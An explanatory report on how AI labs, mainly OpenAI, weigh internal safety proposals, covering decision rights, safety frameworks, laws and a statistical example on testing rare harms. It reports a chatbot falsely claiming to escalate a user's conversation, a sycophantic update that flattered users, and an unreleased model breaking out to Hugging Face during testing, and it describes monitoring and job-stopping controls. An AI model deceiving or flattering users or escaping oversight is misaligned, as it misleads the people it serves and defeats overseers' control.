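# How AI developers evaluate and reject safety proposals that would change their own products

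## What counts as a safety proposal, and whose decision is it?

An AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells products based on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which are both chatbots. Labs employ people to look for ways these products could hurt someone, and those people sometimes recommend changes. A safety proposal is an internal recommendation to change, restrict, delay or withdraw a product, or to change how the lab trains it, in order to reduce harm.

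A company judging a safety proposal for its own product is in an awkward position, because accepting it may delay the product, slow it down or make it less appealing. Outsiders rarely see how the company decides. They see a feature appear or a launch slip, and occasionally a former employee describes a warning that the company did not act on.

Under this definition, a user's complaint or a paper showing that long chats can feed delusions is not a safety proposal until somebody inside the lab asks for a change because of it. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, went through more than a million words of one man's conversations with ChatGPT. Over nearly a month the man, Allan Brooks, came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. The chatbot falsely replied that it was escalating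 the conversation for internal review, but a complaint made that way reaches nobody who could act on it.

### The kinds of proposal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a base model, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then runs reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with a mix of measures called reward signals, and training shifts the model towards responses that score well. The resulting candidate goes through automated tests, hands-on testing by staff and safety checks. The last step is an A/B test, in which some users get the changed product, others keep the old one, and the company compares their behaviour.

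A proposal can arrive at any point in that sequence, or long after it. Close to a launch, someone may ask the lab to delay or cancel the release. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that OpenAI cancelled its latest model in the autumn of 2026 over safety problems found in testing.

Adding a safeguard usually means leaving the model unchanged and putting something around it. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company now reroutes sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones. A change of default behaviour alters what the model does when nobody has told it otherwise. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that ChatGPT should no longer tell people whether to leave their boyfriends, but should help them think the question through.

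Withdrawing a release is a blunt way to change a product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulses. Part of the cause was probably a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought could favour agreeable answers. OpenAI later changed how it uses feedback in training, a kind of change that users are less likely to notice than any of the others.

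None of these announcements names the person who first asked for the change or anyone who argued against it, so they are good evidence of what labs can do but not of how labs decide.

### Who makes them

Red-teamers attack a model to find out what harm they can get out of it. OpenAI uses both its own and outside red-teamers for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. Because they work before a release, their proposals tend to concern launches. Alignment researchers study how to make a model act as its developers intend, so they more often want changes to its training. Trust-and-safety staff deal with abuse and harm to users once the product is out. Labs also take outside advice. OpenAI, for example, worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on ways to score long conversations, and it announced an advisory group of experts in mental health, youth development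 and human-computer interaction.

Such jobs are fairly new in the wider industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do this work in companies, where it is usually called "responsible AI". In the older studies, the work typically began with one employee who cared about it. Studies from about 2023 onward describe dedicated roles, steering committees and oversight boards that draw on several departments. Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Most of the studies rely on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and they cover all sorts of firms, including start-ups. The review is therefore better evidence of how staff experience the work than of how often leading labs reject safety proposals.

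Some proposals never get written. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) looks at an organisation with a well-structured process and a governance team that patiently coached its colleagues. Yet when the researchers asked a data scientist what concerns a project might raise, the data scientist immediately said it raised none.

### The route a proposal takes

In a hypothetical case, a lab runs a popular chatbot that will keep talking for as long as the user does. An analyst on the trust-and-safety team has read a batch of very long conversations in which users grew more distressed, or more convinced of something untrue. She proposes that the chatbot suggest a break after several hours. Users could dismiss the suggestion and carry on. The change is small, but it would interrupt the company's keenest users.

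Real products have break reminders. On 4 August 2025 OpenAI added a pop-up to ChatGPT to tell users they have been chatting a while and ask whether it is a good time for a break. Users can click one button to keep chatting or another labelled "This was helpful". *How To use Claude's Reflect dashboard* (Bonifacic, 2026) covers break reminders in Anthropic's chatbot. A lab can therefore approve this kind of proposal, and the analyst at the imaginary lab has to win that approval.

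Labs publish more about how they approve models than about how they handle colleagues' suggestions, so the usual route has to be pieced together. A proposal starts as a written case that describes the harm, how often it seems to happen, what should change, and why the change would help. The analyst's team lead reads it first and can send it on, ask for more, or drop it. The lead's own reporting line may matter a good deal, because a proposal sent up towards a head of safety has different readers from one sent up towards a head of product. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the company denied August 2026 press reports that it had broken up its Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, and said that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety.

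If the lead backs it, the proposal goes to a review meeting with product managers, engineers and perhaps someone from legal or policy. These meetings aren't always hostile to safety concerns. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes central teams at technology and consulting firms that choose which AI ideas their company pursues. In the discussions it reports about choosing among early ideas, ethical risks often came first, and participants rejected some ideas mainly because of them. But nobody had built those products yet, and a company loses little by turning down an idea. Deng and colleagues report that people arguing for the safer course frequently meet pushback from leadership when that course costs money or delays a launch.

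Then somebody decides, quite possibly the head of the product. The decision may come with a condition, such as building the reminder, showing it to a small share of users and reporting the results. A careful lab also writes down its reasons. OpenAI promises to do so in its safety framework. A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes clauses under which OpenAI will document reports to its internal safety advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. That procedure exists for severe harms such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, so a break reminder would probably never go through it.

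Appeal is the least settled step. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise a concern about violations, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Some public bodies have gone further. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of suggestions for a government-run AI project, cites the Differing Professional Opinions process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example. An employee there can report a concern such as a possible safety failure at a power plant. A panel considers it, and the employee can appeal if the panel's answer seems inadequate. The same work acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using official channels for dissent.

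*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how labs report their tests, includes an invented example in which three of eight members of a safety team dispute a risk rating. A panel of three outside experts spends three days on the dispute and upholds the rating by two to one. The chief executive then gets a briefing on both the majority and dissenting positions.

### Being heard, signing off and stopping

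After a rejection, the analyst's options depend on her team's power. An advisory role gives the team the right to be heard before a decision, but not to stop it. A sign-off is an approval that a step needs before it can go ahead. A veto is the power to stop a step, and either nobody or only a named higher body can set it aside. An override is a higher authority's decision to go against a recommendation, a refused sign-off or a veto.

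People use "sign-off" and "veto" loosely, but the difference is clearest when the safety team does nothing. If the release needs the team's sign-off, it waits. If the team holds only a veto, the release goes out. A sign-off requirement that the chief executive can quickly override gives the team little more power than an advisory role, unless the override leaves a record that somebody will have to explain later.

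Some of OpenAI's safety evaluations could block the launch of its sycophantic update, but those dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. A handful of expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B results look good.

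The testers had, in effect, been advisers. Under the new commitment, concerns like theirs can block a release, but the word "blocking" does not specify who makes that decision or who can overrule it.

### What happens if nobody decides

The default outcome, meaning what happens if nobody decides, goes against the person with the proposal, whether the proposal is to stop a launch or to add the break reminder. A scheduled launch goes ahead unless someone stops it, and each day without a decision leaves less time to do that. The chatbot is already live and working, and it stays as it is unless the analyst persuades other people to write the code for the reminder, test it and live with the results.

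In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff often had to fit their checks into timelines set by model developers or product teams, and had too little time for a meaningful evaluation.

A veto over releases would let the analyst's team hold back a new model, but the team could not use it to make anyone add a reminder to a product that is already out. At most, the team could block the next update until it included the reminder, a bargaining move that uses up goodwill. The reminder is also a product change, so it would have to pass the lab's ordinary tests before users saw it.

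A lab's general philosophy can set the default before anyone meets to discuss a particular proposal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* covers the resignation of David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He said that the company relies heavily on "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Under that policy, launching is the default, and a problem has to emerge before a stronger safeguard is justified. Robinson wants an approach closer to that of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and its cancellation of a model in autumn 2026 suggests that it sometimes does.

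Developers do depart from their defaults when the evidence is strong enough. Before OpenAI launched the sycophantic update, much the same worry rested on a few testers' sense that something was wrong. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

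### Why a lab may rightly refuse

A lab that approved every safety proposal would be badly run, and probably less safe. Some proposals do not work. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to remove bias from a model by deleting the data on sex, against well-established principles in fairness research. Other proposals annoy users without helping them. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to users about comments that moderators had removed. Many of the conversations turned defensive, participants found the bots condescending, and the researchers had to rewrite the instructions for a second wave. A break reminder could cause similar annoyance if it interrupted a novelist in the fourth hour of an edit. A proposal may also reduce safety overall. The engineers who build the reminder might otherwise have improved the lab's ability to spot a user in crisis, and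 someone who finds the reminder annoying may move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

A lab makes a false rejection when it refuses a proposal it should have approved, and a false acceptance when it approves one it should have refused. Any lab that decides on imperfect evidence will make some of both, but false acceptances are easier to notice. If a lab adds a pointless pop-up, users complain within days. If it wrongly rejects a reminder, nothing in the product shows the mistake, and the lab may discover it only if somebody gets hurt and a colleague remembers the memo proposing it.

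## What do the labs' own rules say about who can approve, block or overrule?

A proposal to add a break reminder goes to the people who run the product, but labs' safety frameworks set out a different route for a proposal to hold back a model because it could help somebody make a biological weapon. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version in April 2025. In the second version, OpenAI names the group that gives advice, the executive who decides and the board that can reverse the decision.

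### Which harms and which models OpenAI's framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates passes five tests. There must be a plausible way for the harm to happen, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in that form or on that scale with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

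Each area has two thresholds. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It has Critical capability if it opens up an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it promises safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

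OpenAI's rules cover every frontier model it plans to release. They also cover agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that it uses only inside the company, if they are a big enough advance. Most updates to existing models are exempt, but the rules apply if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. They also apply to an older model if OpenAI changes how people can use it so much that the earlier reports no longer fit. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders, decides whether the rules apply in doubtful cases, which is one of the few questions on which it has the final say.

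### From test results to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it runs before release. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold, and it collects the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by expert red-teamers or a laboratory study by an outside evaluator. The group is supposed to weigh all the evidence, not only the scores, and to consider how reliable the tests were. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

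If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers how the severe harm could happen, which protections address each path, how well they work, and how much risk remains with them in place. The group can then say it is confident in the safeguards and recommend release, or ask for more testing of them. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release, such as one limited to certain customers.

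OpenAI does not list a recommendation against release among these options. The group could come close by insisting on a safeguard that nobody has built yet, but its advice always sets conditions for releasing the model.

All of this goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can see how the process works, ask for reports and review decisions. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course when necessary.

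Suppose a lab with these rules is about to launch a model that crosses the High threshold for cyberattacks. Two days before the launch, the advisory group finds that the system for spotting malicious users misses too many of them, and recommends releasing the model only to vetted security firms. The chief executive can take that advice, or release the model to everyone and accept the remaining risk. The board can still step in, but the framework has no waiting period between the chief executive's decision and the launch, so the board's committee might be reviewing a model that has been out for a week.

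The Safety Advisory Group's role is advisory, so a chief executive who goes against it is overriding a recommendation. Only the board can overrule the chief executive. The promise not to release a High model without adequate safeguards binds the company more than a general statement of good intentions would, but the chief executive decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and also wants to ship the product or at least answers for its sales.

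### The clauses that matter most to someone with a proposal

OpenAI states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it cannot block a decision by endlessly prolonging the debate. Leadership can decide without the group's participation. There is a decent reason for this, since a panel that could delay a launch by not finishing its report would effectively have a veto, and could use it without having to argue that the model was dangerous. The drawback is that leadership need not wait for the group's advice. If the group is still arguing on launch day, the model can be released, which is the same default that worked against the analyst in the earlier example.

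The chief executive, or whoever is standing in for them, also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them, so a member who has repeatedly argued against launches needs the approval of the leadership that wanted those launches to serve again. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a majority of worried members may not be able to make their view the group's recommendation. Most companies choose their internal advisers this way, and it need not make anyone timid, but the group is not independent of the person it advises.

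OpenAI wants its advisory group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", provided that they still reduce the risk of severe harm. If a filter on a few dangerous kinds of question reduces the risk as much as a three-month delay, the delay only keeps a useful product from people. But when nobody knows whether the filter is as effective, a member who favours delay must argue against both the product team and the group's own instructions, while leadership has no matching instruction to prefer caution.

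OpenAI may also relax its own safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions are fairly strict on paper. The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other companies' products already cause. Marginal risk affects the process even when nobody invokes the clause, because the group already takes rivals' releases into account when it assesses safeguards.

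Other clauses help the person who objects. Employees may report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so they can see, for example, that a launch went ahead without the extra testing the group wanted. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for releasing major models, though it may redact or summarise it. It does not promise to tell the public when the group advised otherwise.

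Changes to the framework go through the same process. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive can therefore rewrite rules meant to constrain the chief executive, unless the board objects.

Outside readers disagreed about how much the 2025 version commits OpenAI to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post published soon afterward, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it complained that the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, which it said makes the framework not much of a commitment. Two members of the advisory group could therefore agree on every fact in a Safeguards Report but disagree about whether the risk is "sufficiently" small, and the text would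 not settle who was right.

### The rewrite, and what OpenAI has added in the meantime

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two causes. OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and during testing another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

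With the announcement, OpenAI introduced a rule requiring classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text that a model reads or writes). The classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and running them takes roughly 20% more computing power. They are compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, and for all use of Astra with tools. So a lab can approve an internal safety measure that needs substantially more computing power, though in this case OpenAI did so after a break-in.

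OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November 2026. When it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model, it linked to the April 2025 version. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated another model Critical on 5 November and offered it only to a small group of vetted customers, so the old levels were evidently still in use.

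In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, so that order of events is awkward. For cyberattacks, the 2025 rule was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The post on Astra has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so OpenAI could argue that it has now specified them. But it published that section together with the rating, when the model was nearly ready to ship, and a standard is harder to set when the product it applies to is already built.

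In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models change in unexpected ways as they grow more capable, and it doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. It was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

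The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the first guidelines, developers should check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further work. They should store records of what agents do where nobody can edit them afterwards. A monitoring system should be able to alert a person on call and pause a run automatically before it does harm. The guidelines apply only to the reinforcement learning stage, not to the use of a model inside the company or its release to the public.

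By November part of this had become a working rule. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and can stop any of them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identity number when a researcher starts it and sends that number with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system stops the job, Control Room refuses its later requests, and output stops within 35 seconds. Any research job that uses a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room itself breaks down, every request is refused.

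Whereas the Preparedness Framework lets a launch go ahead while the advisory group is still deliberating, Control Room blocks a research job by default until its safety case is approved. Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on someone being brave enough to object. The safety case is a full sign-off, enforced by software. Raj does not report who approves the safety cases, though, and that person's independence matters as much as the software. Control Room covers research jobs, while the systems that serve ChatGPT to the public have their own means of taking a model down.

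*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November, puts these pieces in sequence. OpenAI keeps a model in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, while researchers develop it. It tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely during use inside the company, and it adds protections against misuse when it releases the model to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company may take these decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's committee oversees them. Because referral to the group is optional, the group may not see every review and so may not be able to advise on all of them.

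### How far other labs' rules resemble OpenAI's

Most of the large labs have adopted the idea of thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Amazon, G42 and Magic. OpenAI modelled its two reports partly on Anthropic's, and its five tests for tracking a risk partly on Meta's framework.

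The policies differ in how much they leave to judgement. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. A fixed number has some appeal for an employee who wants to stop something, because a manager cannot argue away a score as they could a concern. It works less well when no benchmark measures the danger. OpenAI uses holistic judgement, which lets it consider any kind of evidence but also explain away any kind of evidence.

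*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the framework's first version, praised OpenAI for letting its board overrule leadership, which it called a rare commitment for a leading lab. It also noted that Anthropic had promised to have its board approve any changes to its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and to share test results with the board. OpenAI's leadership can therefore change its framework without the board acting, though the board can reverse the change. As the discussion described Anthropic's policy, changes would not take effect until the board approved them.

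Anthropic also said then that it designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the capability level that worried it, so that a model would not cross a threshold unnoticed between tests. Such a buffer gives safety staff time they would otherwise have to ask for.

A board that must approve changes to a safety policy can also approve weaker rules. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. An Anthropic employee who wants to stop a training run can no longer cite the old pledge, and has to show that stopping would not simply give a rival the lead. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases is narrower, because it applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable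 safeguards.

### What laws and public pledges add

Until recently these frameworks were voluntary. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presented the Preparedness Framework as part of the company's progress on promises it made at international summits in Bletchley and Seoul. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI that goes with the EU's AI Act.

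The legal document covers less severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It applies to risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also covers more types of risk. Besides cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, it includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

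OpenAI promises not to release a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level until further measures have reduced the risk enough. When it does accept a risk, it must document why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. That last duty could help someone whose warning the company has rejected. For example, if a memo accepts a risk because a filter catches nearly all attempts, anyone who finds that it doesn't has an obvious reason to reopen the question. For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI must also update its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to think its original justification no longer holds.

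The chief executive still makes the final decision on deployment under the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, to which OpenAI refers readers for details. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary provides oversight for the purposes of the EU code, but the document does not explicitly give it the power to stop a release. Only senior people can formally propose changes to the document, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and the company's executives, so an analyst with an idea would first have to persuade one of them. The legal department runs the process. OpenAI must present important changes to the board's safety committee and to the Irish board, and publish them, with its reasons, within 30 days.

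OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says the legal document applies parts of it to specific duties. So the laws have made the company document more and explain itself to more people, but have left its internal division of power largely unchanged.

A White House accord has added outside scrutiny to the labs' own rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary agreement, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), which it presented as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Their first assessments concentrate on training and on the use of models inside the company.

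*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in Zvi's AI newsletter, quotes some of the terms of Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI. A team of six from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

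Zvi is glad of the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access for evaluators that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. He suspects the company is backing away from that pledge. The assessors' approval is not required. They can find a problem and make it public, which gives employees with the same worry something to cite, but leadership decides what to do about it.

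Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also intend to set up a standards body by early 2027. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* covers a blog post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of shared capability thresholds. They argue that common standards would keep the labs that put safety first from losing out. If competitors adopted such a rule, it would weaken the case for the exception that OpenAI's own framework makes for what rivals do.

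### Four routes inside one company

OpenAI may apply different rules to a safety proposal depending on its subject. The table shows who holds which power under each set of rules. The last row covers the ordinary launch process, which OpenAI's sycophantic update passed through in April 2025.

| Route | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse or stop it | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
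| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive picks | The board | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts where appropriate | As in the Preparedness Framework | As in the Preparedness Framework; the Irish board has oversight in the EU | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
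| Safety cases and Control Room, autumn 2026 | The researchers who want to run the job, presumably | An approver whom Raj does not name | Monitoring systems can stop a job within 35 seconds | Agents that misbehave during research |
| Ordinary launch review | Testers, safety staff and product teams | Not stated in OpenAI's account of the 2025 update | Since 2025, concerns about behaviour can block a launch | Flattery, emotional dependence and most other everyday harms |

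### The harms that fall outside

Most of the proposals described in the previous section would fall under the last row of the table. The Preparedness Framework's criteria almost automatically exclude the break reminder. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over weeks, so it is not immediate, and it can usually be remedied. People could become dependent on other products before 2021, which makes it hard to call the harm net new. The model that caused the harm might also be an ordinary update to an existing one, which the rules usually don't cover. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that flatters its users or talks to a thirteen-year-old as though she were an adult.

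OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk, but the 2025 version dropped the category. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, recalls that the old Critical threshold described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. Zvi found this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but he does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

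OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This has some merit, because a narrow remit can make a small group more effective. A Safety Advisory Group that also had to rule on break reminders and the chatbot's tone would have less time for bioweapons, and its members may know little about adolescent psychology.

The line depends on how a harm happens as much as on how large it is. A chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could seriously hurt thousands of them, one at a time, without any event that would meet the tests. The legal definition has a similar gap, because its threshold of 50 deaths applies to a single incident.

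The governance framework covers harmful manipulation, but its examples are influence operations and election interference, not a lonely user who stops seeing friends. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing before release. Unlike the other three risks, manipulation has no table of tiers, so a colleague who is worried about it has no threshold to point to before a launch.

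OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that address persuasion risks outside the framework. They include restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully live up to the Model Spec.

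The analyst with the break reminder can reasonably argue, quoting her own company's Model Spec, that a chatbot which keeps a distressed person talking until four in the morning does not show care. But the Model Spec describes good behaviour and does not set out who may hold back a release. If the head of product disagrees with her reading, neither the Preparedness Framework nor its legal companion sends the dispute to the Safety Advisory Group or the board.

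After the sycophantic update, OpenAI committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch. This is the nearest thing to a rule for such cases, but it covers launches, and the analyst wants to change a product that is already out.

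## What does a safety proposal have to show to be accepted?

No lab publishes a checklist for proposals like the analyst's break reminder, but the head of product will ask her some predictable questions. Will people use the chatbot less, or like it less? Will the change get in the way of users who have done nothing wrong? How much time and computing power will it take? How good is the evidence that the harm happens and that the change would reduce it? Could the company end up in court? Will customers move to a competitor that hasn't made the change?

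A lab can measure how a safety change affects product use within two weeks, but the change's effect on a rare harm may not show up in any test the lab is willing to run.

### What a two-week test can detect

In this invented example, the analyst's lab agrees to a two-week A/B test in which one million users get the reminder and another million don't. She is worried about severe crises, such as a delusion that puts someone in hospital, which affect 1 user in 100,000 each year.

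At that rate, a million users would have 10 crises a year, so over two weeks the group without the reminder should expect 10 × 14/365, or about 0.4. There is a 68% chance that this group has none. In that case, even a reminder that prevented every crisis would look useless, because neither group would have had any. If a single crisis does occur, nobody could tell whether the reminder would have prevented it.

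Use of the product is far easier to measure. Suppose that half the users normally come back in the second week, and that the reminder cuts this number by 1%, from 500,000 people to 495,000. Chance alone typically makes two groups of this size differ by about 700 people, so the product manager can be almost certain that the reminder caused the drop of 5,000.

The write-up of the test will therefore list a definite drawback and no detectable benefit. Both findings are correct, but the second is almost no evidence against the reminder, because even a perfect reminder would probably have produced the same result. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a reminder that halves the harm, the lab would need about 47 crises in the group without it, which would take nearly five million users in each group for a year. The lab would also have to learn of every crisis, and people who end up in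 hospital don't usually tell the company that makes their chatbot.

The benefit could still be large. If the lab has 300 million users, about 3,000 of them have such a crisis each year, and a reminder that prevented only one in five of these crises would spare 600 people a year.

A measured loss tends to outweigh an unmeasured benefit, even if everyone in the meeting is conscientious. Someone in the company is responsible for the number of returning users and can watch it fall on a chart. The benefit is crises that don't happen, to people nobody can identify. Companies usually require a change to prove itself in a test before it goes to everyone, which is a good rule for most product ideas, since most of them don't help. But when the harm is as rare as these crises, companies that follow the rule reject effective safeguards along with useless ones. A similar imbalance favoured releasing OpenAI's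 sycophantic update despite some testers' doubts.

### Better evidence for rare harms

The analyst should probably count something more common than a crisis. OpenAI estimated in a 2025 post about sensitive conversations that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the rate were the same for her lab's chatbot, a million users would include about 700 such people each week, which is enough for a test. The table compares the three measures, assuming the reminder halves the number of crises and cuts warning signs by a fifth.

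| Measure, per million users | Without the reminder | With the reminder | Gap | Typical gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return in the second week | 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 700 |
| Severe crises in two weeks | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Users with warning signs in one week | 700 | 560 | 140 | 35 |

A drop in warning signs is weaker evidence than a drop in crises. The reminder might only persuade people to end one long conversation and start another, which could hide the signs without helping anyone. The analyst could partly address this problem by having clinicians read a sample of conversations from both groups.

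Someone proposing a safety change could ask the lab to decide, before testing it, how large a loss of returning users it would accept. For example, the lab might agree to keep a reminder if warning signs fall by at least 10% and returning users fall by no more than 1%. Without that agreement, the lab will probably treat any loss as a reason to refuse.

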